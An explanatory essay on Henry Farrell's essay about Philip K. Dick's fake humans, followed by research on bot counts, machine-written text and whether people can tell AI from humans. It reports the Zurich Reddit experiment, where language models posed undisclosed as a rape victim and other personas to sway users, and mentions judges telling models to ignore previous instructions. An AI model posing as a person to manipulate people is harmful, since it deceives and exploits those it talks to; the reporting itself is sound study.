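# Henry Farrell on Philip K. Dick's fake humans and machine-written text

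## What the essay argued

In *Philip K. Dick and the Fake Humans* (2017), the political scientist Henry Farrell compared the internet with the worlds of Philip K. Dick, an American science fiction writer who died in 1982. Farrell argued that people online can no longer tell who or what is real, a problem Dick wrote about throughout his career. People who worry about what technology does to politics usually cite George Orwell's *1984*, with its all-seeing state, or Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs and conditioning keep everyone content, but Farrell thought neither book fit.

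Farrell holds a chair at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies and, according to his website, works on democracy and the politics of the internet. The University of Toronto's Munk School lists him as a co-founder of Crooked Timber, the academic blog whose readers disputed the essay soon after it came out.

*Boston Review* printed the essay on pages 173 to 179 of a special issue, *Global Dystopias* (2017), which Junot Díaz edited and which Haymarket Books dates to 17 November 2017. The magazine put it online two months later, on 16 January 2018, the date that Farrell gives on his own site. The date matters. Farrell was writing about bots, meaning accounts or programs that act online automatically, often while passing for a person. He wrote before the arrival of large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write fluent text of their own. He has come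 back to the subject since: he reposted the essay in November 2024 as *The PKD Dystopia*, and he and Dan Wang took up Dick again in the *Financial Times* in August 2026, in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?*

### The novels

Farrell argued that Dick had a feeling for a world in which the real and the fake blend together. He thought Dick was arguably worse at predicting technology than most science fiction writers, and noted that Dick usually wrote in a hurry and for money, and sometimes on drugs.

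Farrell mainly discusses *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the novel on which Ridley Scott loosely based the film *Blade Runner*. A war has left Earth nearly uninhabitable, and the law, which Sims quotes in *The Dangers of Individualism and the Human Relationship to Technology*, gives every emigrant an android of a type he chooses. Some androids kill their owners, escape and live among people. Galvan argues in *Entering the Posthuman Collective* that a fugitive that can blend in with ordinary society unsettles the category of the human. Bounty hunters look for the androids with the Voight-Kampff test, which measures empathy. According to Farrell, the test does not work very well, and manufacturers keep making androids harder to detect, each reasoning that if it does not build a more human-like android, a competitor will.

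Farrell's comparison covered fake worlds as well as fake people, and he took his fake world from *Ubik* (1969). Its characters lie in cold storage, neither dead nor alive, and share a dream in which a rocket ship may turn back into a Boeing 747 and then into a biplane. Farrell also liked the apartment door that argues with the hero and won't open because he hasn't tipped it, and he could imagine somebody pitching the idea to venture capitalists.

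### How the argument runs

Farrell began by arguing that the standard dystopias assume technology does what its makers want. Big Brother sees everything, and Huxley's conditioning works on everyone. Farrell took the point from the sociologist Kieran Healy, who had noticed that sweeping critics of Silicon Valley often resemble its boosters, since both believe the sales pitch. Farrell argued that the real technology is less reliable. Facebook, Amazon and Google collect data on what people want, but the data are patchy and the algorithms that sort them make mistakes. The companies and other manipulators then try to steer people, so the next round of data reflects the steering as well as what people want. Each round makes it harder for a company to interpret its data.

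Dick had made much the same point in a speech that Farrell does not use. In *The Android and The Human*, Dick (1972) told a science fiction convention in Vancouver that Orwell's state should already have arrived, since the gadgets and the will were there, but nobody was listening to it. He said that if the government tried to rule people through electrodes in their brains, it would give the contract to the lowest bidder. Officials would press the switch for national grief, and the whole population would burst out laughing.

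Farrell wrote that the internet is "less a system than an ecology", rather than a means of total control. He described it as full of odd niches and of things that have adapted to exploit them by deceit. Scammers had built algorithms that stitched together books from Wikipedia and other people's books, then sold them on Amazon. Two bots, each reacting to the other's price, raised the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93. The textbook example is funny but weak, because neither bot was posing as a person. It shows automation getting out of hand rather than deceit.

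Ashley Madison, a dating site for people who want to cheat on their spouses, is a much better example. After hackers broke into the site, Annalee Newitz of Gizmodo examined its source code and found that the company had created more than 70,000 female bots to send men millions of messages. Farrell's "tens of thousands" of fembots is, if anything, an understatement. Fortune (2016) described the bots as more or less the sales force, because a man who opened a free account immediately heard from an apparently interested woman and had to buy credits to reply. The parent company eventually confirmed the practice and said it had ended by late 2015.

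Turning to politics, Farrell compared the mostly shared illusions in Dick's novels to the network television of Dick's America, which was perhaps false but the same for everybody. Online, people choose their own mix of sources and so share only some of their facts. One man stormed into Comet Ping Pong, a Washington pizzeria, because conspiracy sites had convinced him that Hillary Clinton ran a child trafficking ring there. Farrell argued that fakes can get into such fractured worlds more easily. He did not explain why, but presumably a fake person meets fewer sceptics in a small, like-minded group than in front of a national audience.

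Farrell's main example was Twitter. It never became a true mass medium, but politicians and journalists got their news there, so a bot could reach influential people. Some bots only retweeted other bots. Others took part in Sybil attacks, in which an operator creates many false identities to get inside an organisation or wreck a particular conversation. President Trump had retweeted a flattering message from what appeared to be a bot.

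Farrell's central claim follows from this. He wrote that the worst effect of manipulation is "existential distrust", the state in which people no longer know what or whom to believe, and that this may have nothing to do with whether the propaganda succeeds. Bots spread rumours, people spread rumours about bots, and soon nobody can tell whether a trend comes from a crowd or a script.

This claim would stand even if researchers proved that Russian bots had not shifted a single vote in 2016, because it doesn't depend on the bots having changed votes. Farrell does need evidence of the distrust, though, and the essay offers only anecdotes. The studies he cited count bots and retweets, which don't measure distrust.

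### Dick's own fake humans

Farrell took his key quotation, "Fake realities will create fake humans," from *How to Build a Universe That Doesn't Fall Apart Two Days Later*, a speech that Dick wrote in 1978 and that later opened a 1985 collection of his stories. Dick (1978) argued that media companies, governments, corporations and religious or political groups manufacture false worlds and feed them to people, who become false themselves. These people then make false worlds of their own and sell them to others, who turn into "forgeries of themselves".

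A fake human can be either a program that passes for a person or a person made inauthentic by living among fakes. Farrell quoted the passage about people but wrote almost entirely about programs, and he named nobody whom bots had made inauthentic.

Dick cared more about the people than the machines. *Science-fiction...comes of age* (Walsh, 1972), a local newspaper's preview of his Vancouver speech, gave its topic as the contrast between "the authentic person and the reflex machine". In the speech, Dick said that the theme of machines masquerading as humans, the plot of his most famous novel, now seemed obsolete to him. To become an android, as he used the word, is to let others make you into a means. This takes obedience and above all predictability, since a flashlight that lights only now and then is useless. He told a story about a pigeon that was rewarded with corn for inspecting parts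 on an assembly line and kept inspecting them after the corn ran out. He thought a human would have rejected a good part now and then out of boredom.

Three years later, in *Man, Android and Machine*, Dick (1975) changed his definition again, calling an android a thing "generated to deceive us in a cruel way" and adding that its origin did not matter. In his view, a biological human who feels nothing for others counts as an android, and a machine that stops its work to help you counts as human. Barlow (1991), in *Victimized Victimizers*, concludes that Dick never reached a single definition, which seems right. The Ashley Madison bots fit the 1975 version, but a pricing bot on Amazon does not, because it deceives nobody.

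Farrell's reading is accurate, but his essay leaves out Dick's faith that people can resist fakes and his advice to use fakery against tyranny. Near the end of the 1978 speech, Dick reversed himself and declared that the manufactured fakes "never penetrate to the heart of true human beings". He had feared for his children as they watched television, then decided that they took in what they saw and rejected it when they had to. In 1972 he had put the same faith in Californian teenagers, because he thought they were too restless to be indoctrinated. His advice for surviving a tyranny was to cheat, lie, forge documents and "fake it", so fakery in Dick is sometimes people's best defence.

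Farrell also draws a neater contrast with Orwell than Dick did. In his 1978 speech, Dick credited Orwell with showing that whoever controls the meaning of words controls the people who use them, and added that television made total control of the viewer possible. But Farrell could have used the speech to support his point about fractured media. Dick said in it that communication breaks down when people's private worlds differ too much, and that this breakdown is the real illness.

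### From distrust to a damaged democracy

The essay does not explain why democracy would suffer if people did not know whom to believe, when they might simply vote as before. Farrell worked out an answer later the same year with Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist. *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018) treats a whole country as an information system with weak points that an attacker can exploit.

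In *Information Attacks on Democracies*, a summary of their paper, Farrell and Schneier (2018) divided citizens' political knowledge into two kinds. Common political knowledge is what nearly everyone agrees on, including who the political actors are, how elections work, and that votes count. Contested political knowledge covers what people disagree about, such as tax rules or how much of the economy the government should run.

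Autocracies and democracies need opposite mixtures of shared knowledge and uncertainty. In a stable autocracy, everybody knows who will be in charge next year, and the regime gains if nobody knows which opposition groups exist or how much support they have. In a stable democracy, nobody knows who will be in charge after the next election, but everybody has to know who the parties and groups are, what they stand for and roughly how many people back them. Without that knowledge, citizens cannot form coalitions or judge an argument by who is making it. Before the Arab Spring, Tunisia's government made everyone profess support for the regime, so no citizen could tell how many others hated it. Flooding, which means overwhelming public debate with noise or fakery, can likewise make citizens of a democracy lose track of who holds which view.

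In a hypothetical case, a legislator asks the public about a measure and receives 600 messages for it and 400 against. Word then spreads that up to 300 of the supporting messages may come from bots, so real support could be anywhere from 300 to 600. Supporters outnumber opponents only if fewer than 200 of the messages are fake. Nobody can now tell which side is larger, though no one has changed their mind about the measure. A believable rumour of 300 fakes does as much damage as 300 actual fakes, even if there are no bots, which is why Farrell's remark about rumours of Twitterbots matters.

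One possible remedy is to check a random sample. Suppose the legislator picks 50 of the 600 at random, telephones the senders and finds that 45 are real. Then about 540 of the 600 are probably real, and even a pessimistic estimate from so small a sample puts the real supporters ahead of the 400. In *Democracy's Dilemma* (2019), Farrell and Schneier proposed such sampling and auditing, along with some authentication of commenters, and admitted that people would lose some of their anonymity.

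Something close to the example had already happened in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million. Most looked like form letters or automatic output, and millions carried the names of people who had apparently never sent them. The vast majority of the rest opposed repeal. The pair's follow-up paper, *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Information Attacks* (2019), argued that the damage was to the genuine comments, which now counted for less as evidence of what the public thought.

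That follow-up is also calmer than the Dick essay. Farrell and Schneier judged that a democracy can probably survive flooding better than "confidence attacks", which aim to make people stop believing in elections or the census altogether. They also warned that people who raise the alarm about such attacks can damage the confidence they want to protect, especially if they exaggerate. Farrell runs some risk of this in the Dick essay when he tells readers that nobody knows what to believe anymore.

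Readers of Crooked Timber found other problems when Farrell posted the summary there as *Democracy as an information system* (2018). One, signing as Donald, objected that Americans had lived in different "epistemological universes" for as long as Donald had been paying attention. One reply is that two people can disagree about who rescued the economy and still agree about who won the election, and only the second is common political knowledge. But in *Democracy's Dilemma* Farrell and Schneier also wanted citizens to share a rough understanding of the problems they face, such as climate change, and Donald's objection does apply to that. Another reader, Stephen, pointed to Northern Ireland, where people have never agreed on who the rightful rulers are. Common knowledge seems to come in degrees, and a democracy can apparently keep working, if badly, with less of it than the theory calls for.

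### What readers made of the comparison

Farrell had introduced the essay to the same audience in January in *Futures of the Past* (2018), a post that mostly recommends a book by the novelist John Crowley. He quotes Crowley's view that every imagined future stays tied to the moment that produced it. As time moves on, Crowley argues, that future goes off at a right angle, and the books remain valuable for their beauty and strangeness, not as predictions. Farrell said he was starting from the opposite view, though he limited it by saying that Dick is the best guide to present-day America and less so to other places.

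Farrell can partly answer Crowley. He had already conceded that Dick got the technology wrong, and a commenter named Matt defended Dick for catching "textures and moods" which still resonate. But a mood cannot turn out false, so once Farrell gives up on prediction, Crowley's objection no longer applies and nearly no fact could count against his argument. Crowley posted a friendly comment at the end of the thread about a *New York Times* report on fake followers for sale by the thousand, which he called "a very PKD development".

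A commenter called Cian made a more practical complaint. Bots may be a big deal on Twitter, but they had little effect on a life of work, children and bad health insurance, and on Facebook people mostly talk to people they already know. Farrell had said in the essay that Twitter matters because elites use it, and Cian granted as much, describing the virtual world as the one where journalists and politicians seem to live. That reply supports Farrell's argument about politics, but not his claim that people in general no longer know what to believe. If most people's online contacts are relatives and colleagues, existential distrust could be limited to journalists.

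The sharpest comment came from someone signing as Whirrlaway, who observed that language and social convention have made humans "partially artificial things for a long time". Dick would have agreed, since he suggested in 1972 that people may always have been largely machine-like. Farrell therefore needs to show that bots have made this worse. Whirrlaway also remarked that most people seem to have no trouble knowing what to believe. Farrell's own examples tend to support this. He described conservatives who dismiss conventional news as propaganda and liberals who blame Russia for an election they lost, and both groups are certain of their beliefs and distrust the other side.

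The thread included an apparently fake comment by a "Jannie Williams" that looked like link spam and did not last long.

### Four claims to test

Farrell's comparison of the internet to Philip K. Dick's novels contains four claims that can be checked, although the overall resemblance cannot.

1. Fakes are numerous. Farrell cited estimates that 9 to 15 percent of Twitter accounts were likely fake and that bots produced around a fifth of the measurable political discussion around the 2016 election. Any such count assumes that researchers, at least, can tell a bot from a person.
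2. Ordinary people cannot spot them. Farrell's evidence was that people are about as likely to retweet a bot as a human, which is thin, because someone may pass on a message without caring who wrote it. A proper test would ask people to say which is which.
3. The mixture breeds general distrust. General is the important word. People would have to grow doubtful of true reports and real persons, including those on their own side, and not simply think worse of their opponents.
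4. Living among fakes changes people. Here Dick is on both sides. If he was right in his gloomier moments, people who spend their time among machines should become more uniform and more predictable, and if he was right about his children they should not.

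## How much of the online conversation is machine-made

Both of Farrell's bot figures come from studies that used the same program, BotOrNot (later renamed Botometer), which scores Twitter accounts by how much they resemble known bots. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues used it in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) to estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active accounts were bots. Bessi and Ferrara used it in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016) to estimate that bots wrote about a fifth of the election tweets. Later researchers found several faults in the program, and any such fault affects both estimates.

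### How the program counted bots

Varol and colleagues began with 16,000 accounts of real people and about 15,000 accounts that an earlier team had caught with decoys, which they treated as bots. For each account, the program computed 1,150 features, such as how often it tweeted, how long its name was and how much time passed between its posts. They used these examples to train the program to recognize which features go with bots, and it then gave every new account a score between 0 and 1.

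The researchers scored about 14 million English-language accounts active in late 2015. To count bots, they chose the cutoff score that most accurately sorted accounts already labelled as bot or human. The program classified 9 percent of the accounts as bots when trained on the old bots caught with decoys, and 15 percent when trained on 3,000 newer accounts that volunteers had labelled by looking at the profiles. The range therefore shows how much the estimate depends on the training examples and is not a margin of error.

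Farrell stretched the finding when he applied this range to all Twitter accounts and described the bots as fake. Varol and colleagues studied only active English-language accounts. They also counted accounts that automatically post news links or a user's YouTube activity as bots, though these accounts deceive nobody.

The election figure relies on more extrapolation. Bessi and Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets from about 2.8 million accounts in September and October 2016. Twitter limited how many accounts an outsider could check, so they tested the 50,000 most active, counted those scoring above 0.5 as bots, and got 7,183. They scaled this up to all the accounts and estimated that 400,000 bots had written 3.8 million tweets, or 19 percent of the conversation. This assumes that an account that tweeted once was as likely to be a bot as one that tweeted all day, which is doubtful because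 constant tweeting is one of the signs of a bot. The accounts they flagged wrote 2.3 million tweets, about 11 percent of the total.

### Why the counts are unreliable

Even a good classifier overcounts bots when bots are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a classifier correctly labels 90 percent of the bots and 90 percent of the people. It flags 90 bots, but it also flags 90 of the 900 people. Half of the flagged accounts are people, and a researcher who counts the flags will report 18 percent bots instead of 10. If none of the accounts were bots, the researcher would still report 10 percent.

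The real program did no better than this. Measured against the volunteers' labels, it wrongly flagged 15 percent of people as bots and missed 11 percent of bots. The labelled sample had a disproportionate number of borderline accounts, so the error on Twitter as a whole may have been smaller. But the labels weren't very reliable, since two volunteers labelling the same account agreed only 75 percent of the time.

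Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts that should have been easy to classify, including American and German politicians, self-declared bots, and the accounts that Varol's volunteers had labelled. They weighted the sample so that 15 percent were bots and applied a strict cutoff of 0.76, which earlier researchers had used. Of the flagged accounts, 41 percent belonged to people, and the program missed about 80 percent of the bots. Counting flags would have given a bot share of about 5 percent instead of 15, so a count can be too low as well as too high. The scores also drifted, and over three months 27 percent of the self-declared bots crossed the cutoff at least once.

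Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that the whole method is circular. A classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible flags an account when

P(bot) × P(features | bot) > P(human) × P(features | human).

Here P(bot) is the share of bots among all accounts, which is what the researcher is trying to estimate. Moving the cutoff has the same effect as assuming a different share, so a researcher who expects many bots can get that result by setting a low cutoff.

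Gallwitz and Kreil then examined flagged accounts by hand. An earlier study had reported that 9.9 percent of the Twitter followers of German political parties were bots in 2017. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the study in 2019 with the same cutoff, they got 51.8 percent. They looked closely at 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. Of 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots, 116 showed no sign of automation, and the other five were harmless, such as a feed of Dutch science jobs. At least two accounts were on the list because they had shared an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, which contained the word "vaccinations".

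Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they conclude that the best guess for the number of malicious bots following the German parties is zero. Finding none in 109 accounts is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent, which would be more than 7,000 of the flagged accounts. They also didn't check the accounts that Botometer had classified as human, and a good enough fake would get past a check by hand. Still, they looked for accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion, which is close to what Farrell meant by a fake human, and found none in either sample. Nobody seems to have had a reliable count of Twitter's fake humans when Farrell wrote. The Ashley Madison bots are much better evidence, because Newitz could read the company's code.

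### Who saw the Russian posts

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation close to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans in 2016. Staff wrote many of the posts, so the accounts were often fake Americans rather than bots. Twitter identified the accounts and published the data, so researchers did not need Botometer to find them.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 Americans repeatedly during the election campaign and linked their answers to tweets from the accounts they followed. One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian posts. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the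 last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their minds more between April and the election. They found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and people's opinions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The study is limited because the researchers did not assign the posts at random, and they knew which tweets could have appeared in a feed but not which ones people read.

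This is good evidence against the idea that Russian tweets won the election for Trump, but it does not refute Farrell's claim about distrust, which never depended on the propaganda working. Eady and colleagues did not measure trust. Their design was also poorly suited to detecting the kind of distrust he described, because someone can lose faith in online conversation by reading a news story about trolls without ever meeting one. If such stories raised distrust equally among people with many Russian posts in their feeds and people with none, comparing the two groups would not reveal the increase. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded.

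The inflated bot counts may have worked the same way. If Gallwitz and Kreil are right, much of the alarm about Twitter bots came from researchers and the journalists who reported their numbers. That would weaken Farrell's claim that fakes are numerous but support his claim that rumours about fakes can do the damage without them. He would then have to accept, though, that his essay passed the rumour on.

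### Machine-written text since 2022

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could use a language model to produce fluent text. Researchers then began to estimate how much text was machine-written instead of how many accounts were automated.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies complaints, press releases and job postings. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) uses Pangram, a commercial detector, to check newspaper articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) samples the public web and gives the broadest and most recent estimate.

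| Text | Sample | Share machine-written or machine-edited | Likely error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer finance complaints | 687,241 | 17.7% (August 2024) | About 2 points too high in tests | Liang and colleagues |
| Company press releases | 537,413 | 16.5% to 23.8% on two services (September 2024) | 2 to 3 points too high in tests | Liang and colleagues |
| LinkedIn job postings | 304.3 million | 3% to 4% overall, 5% to 10% at small firms (October 2023) | 1 to 2 points too high in tests | Liang and colleagues |
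| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | 13.7% (July to September 2024) | 2.5 to 3 points too high in tests | Liang and colleagues |
| US newspaper articles | 186,507 | 9.1% (summer 2025) | About 1 in 1,000 human articles wrongly flagged | Russell and colleagues |
| Web pages | 5.1 million, from 2019 to 2026 | About 24% (August 2026) | 22.9% to 24.4% after correction | Visokay and colleagues |

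The rows are not strictly comparable because Liang and colleagues estimated a share of the text, while the other two teams counted whole articles or pages, including some that a person had partly written.

Liang and colleagues avoided having to judge single documents by estimating the share of machine text in a whole batch. They took the word patterns of human text (H) and model-written text (M) and found the share α at which the mixture (1 − α)H + αM best matches the batch. When they tested the method on human and machine text mixed in known proportions, its estimates were slightly too high every time, including 1.8 percent for complaints that contained no machine text. They still call their figures a lower bound, because the method misses machine text that people have heavily edited. These errors run in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel.

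False positives, which made the bot counts unreliable, have little effect on the newspaper results. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody had a language model to write with. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 newspaper articles, but it flagged about 17,000. However, some members of the research team work for the company that sells Pangram. A second detector, GPTZero, also agreed with 98 percent of Pangram's human labels but only 78 percent of its AI labels, so the true share of articles written with AI could be a few percentage points lower.

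Visokay and colleagues corrected for the errors that Botometer's users mostly ignored. The simplest form of such a correction is

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

In the invented case above, the researcher flagged 18 percent and both error rates were 10 percent. The formula gives 8 ÷ 80, or 10 percent, which is the true share. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version with two detectors and separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. They estimated the false positive rates from pages that predate the chatbots. The false negative rates are harder to estimate because they come from test collections. If the detectors miss text from newer models more often, the true share is above 24 percent.

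Most of the growth came from obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them and how important those linking sites are. Machine-written or machine-edited text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the lowest group and 11.6 percent in the highest, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two lowest groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the increase. People visit obscure sites less, so machine-written text probably makes up less than a quarter of what they read on the web. Newspapers show a similar pattern, with 1.7 percent of articles flagged at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones.

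Liang and colleagues saw growth level off by 2024 but could not tell whether people had stopped taking up the tools or the text had become harder to spot. On the web as a whole, the share kept rising, by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

### Machine text and fake people

None of these figures measure the number of fake humans in Farrell's sense. A customer who asks a chatbot to help with a complaint against a bank has a real grievance, and the dog walker offers a real service. Both are real people who asked for the text and put their names to it, so no program is passing for a person.

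The distinction between machine-written text and fake humans is less clear in newspapers. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles from different papers and found that only 7 disclosed the use of AI. A reporter who signs a story written by a model misleads readers about who wrote it, but readers can still telephone the reporter. At the *Argonaut*, Russell and colleagues found only machine-written articles under the names of invented reporters, whom no one could have telephoned. Those reporters are fake humans in the full sense. The detector alone could not have revealed that they were invented, so somebody had to look for the staff.

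Investigators have had to do the same kind of work elsewhere, which is why the best evidence on fake people comes from individual cases.

### The net neutrality comments

The fake comments to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 came from people on both sides of the argument. The New York Attorney General's office traced them and concluded in its 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake.

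About 8.5 million of those came from a campaign for repeal that the largest broadband companies had paid for. The campaign hired marketing firms to sign up supporters by offering rewards such as gift cards. Nearly all of the firms faked the consent instead, submitting comments under the names of real people who had never agreed to anything. The office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew. Three of the firms later paid more than $4 million in penalties.

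Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old college student sent 7.7 million of them, using software and made-up names and addresses. Investigators never identified the source of the rest.

This took little or no artificial intelligence. One student with a script produced more comments than all the genuine commenters combined, who numbered perhaps 4 million. The case supports Farrell's claim about numbers better than any Twitter estimate does, although it concerns a government comment form, where nobody expects a reply and a fake person needed only a name and an opinion.

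### The Reddit experiment

Language models brought fakes that can carry on a conversation. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, without telling anyone. The personas they used included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to guess the other user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from that person's old posts.

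The researchers wanted to know whether the models could change minds, and they reported in a draft that the accounts succeeded at three to six times the human rate. They also reported that users never voiced suspicion that a machine was writing, although that alone does not settle whether people can tell. Reddit said its own systems had caught many of the accounts.

The forum found out because the researchers told its moderators in March 2025, after the posting was over. The moderators, whose rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, complained to the university and made the matter public in late April. Many users were furious that strangers had experimented on them and invented traumas to do it. Reddit's chief lawyer called the study morally and legally wrong and threatened action. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

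The Zurich accounts are the closest match to Farrell's 2018 description, because programs passed for particular people with their own histories, and other people confided in and argued with them. The accounts also show why fake humans are hard to count. The moderators learned about them because the people running them told the moderators, which a scammer or a government would have had no reason to do.

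## Whether people can tell, and what doubt does to trust

The Zurich researchers never asked users of r/changemyview which comments came from a machine. Other researchers have asked people directly, and how well people can tell depends heavily on what they read and how much practice they have.

### Talking to a person and a machine

In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 such games. They ran the test first with 126 psychology students in San Diego and then with 158 paid online volunteers. Each game lasted up to five minutes and typically contained eight messages.

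Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When it was told little more than to pass for human, they picked it only 36 percent of the time. They picked the older GPT-4o, also without the persona, 21 percent of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

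The judges were wrong 73 percent of the time, so they must have noticed a difference between the model and the people and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If they had seen no difference, they would have had to guess, and would have been right about half the time. The model fitted their idea of how a person writes better than the people did. Some judges even chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

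More time did not help judges much. Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted fifteen minutes each, and judges still mistook GPT-5 for the person 59 percent of the time. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the figure could be lower than GPT-4.5's because of the new model or the longer chat. Judges who often used chatbots did no better than the rest.

Most judges made small talk. They did best when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions, and worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Models are trained on a lot of text about both, so a typed version of Dick's Voight-Kampff test would probably fail.

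### Reading an article

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got a very different result with articles. They collected 150 nonfiction articles from American newspapers and magazines, had language models write 150 more under the same headlines, and paid freelancers to tell which were which.

Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing. In a first batch of 60 articles, they caught 57 percent of the machine-written ones but also flagged 52 percent of the human ones, which is little better than chance. They rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five others, who used the models for writing all the time, caught 93 percent of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the human ones.

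Those five went on to read all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. But a majority vote overstates how accurate individual readers are. If five readers are each right 93 percent of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 99.7 percent of the time. One of the five relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. That reader caught 17 percent of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those it wrote after the researchers told it to disguise its style.

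The experienced readers looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The novices suspected any fancy word or neutral tone.

The two experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Length probably explains part of the difference in results. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters, while an article of several hundred words gives a model's habits many more chances to show. The slang also hid the model's usual style. Editing a chatbot's prose for a living also seems to help people recognize it, in a way that chatting with one does not. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, but they suggest that someone should.

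Most people are closer to the novices. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a machine had written self-descriptions, and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. Professionals do not necessarily do better. In a study that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews, 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of machine-written academic passages and 64 percent of human ones.

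### Newer models

People were better at telling humans from bots a few years ago. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a bot. Players correctly guessed which they had met 68 percent of the time overall, and 60 percent when it was a bot.

The best recent test is by Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed 3,824 people pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one from a person and one from a model. On their measure of sensitivity, zero means guessing. When people had to find the machine's answer, they scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When they had to find the person's answer, they scored 1.10 and 0.27. People recognised the machine more easily than the human, though the two tasks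 ought to be equally hard, since finding one answer also identifies the other.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the machine's answers still differed from the human ones in ways that people failed to use. A simple statistical model based on features such as length, typos and punctuation told them apart in 98 percent of the GPT-4 pairs and 93 percent of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5 itself also told them apart much better than people did.

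*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) similarly reports that, in tests on 36,427 documents, the best language models spotted machine-written prose about as well as commercial detectors such as Pangram. A reader worried that a long text is machine-written can therefore get help, but only by trusting another program.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot recognise machine-written news, but their evidence is too weak for so firm a conclusion. They collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, but about 98 percent of the items were machine-written, so the comparison probably rests on around 50 judgements of human text.

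Farrell's second claim, that ordinary people cannot spot the fakes, therefore looks nearly right for short texts and inexperienced readers, but it is wrong for people who work with the models every day and have a whole article to read.

### Mistaking people for machines

A judge who mistakes the model for the human in a Turing test also calls a real person a machine. This happened in 185 of the 254 five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran with the slang-using GPT-4.5.

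People's writing is also mistaken for AI output outside the laboratory. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor whose correspondents accused them of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student whose professor made the same accusation. The student thought her "formulaic" style might resemble a machine's. Two other writers ran their own work through several detectors and got far more false alarms than the detectors' makers report. We can't estimate from these cases how often such mistakes happen, but they suggest that autistic writers are likely to suffer from them.

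Accusers also seem to be giving fewer reasons. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) finds that editors' explanations for flagging text as AI have become shorter, and a growing share cite only a community noticeboard rather than any feature of the text. The paper argues that calling a text AI-like is often a judgement about whether it suits its setting, which may have little to do with who wrote it.

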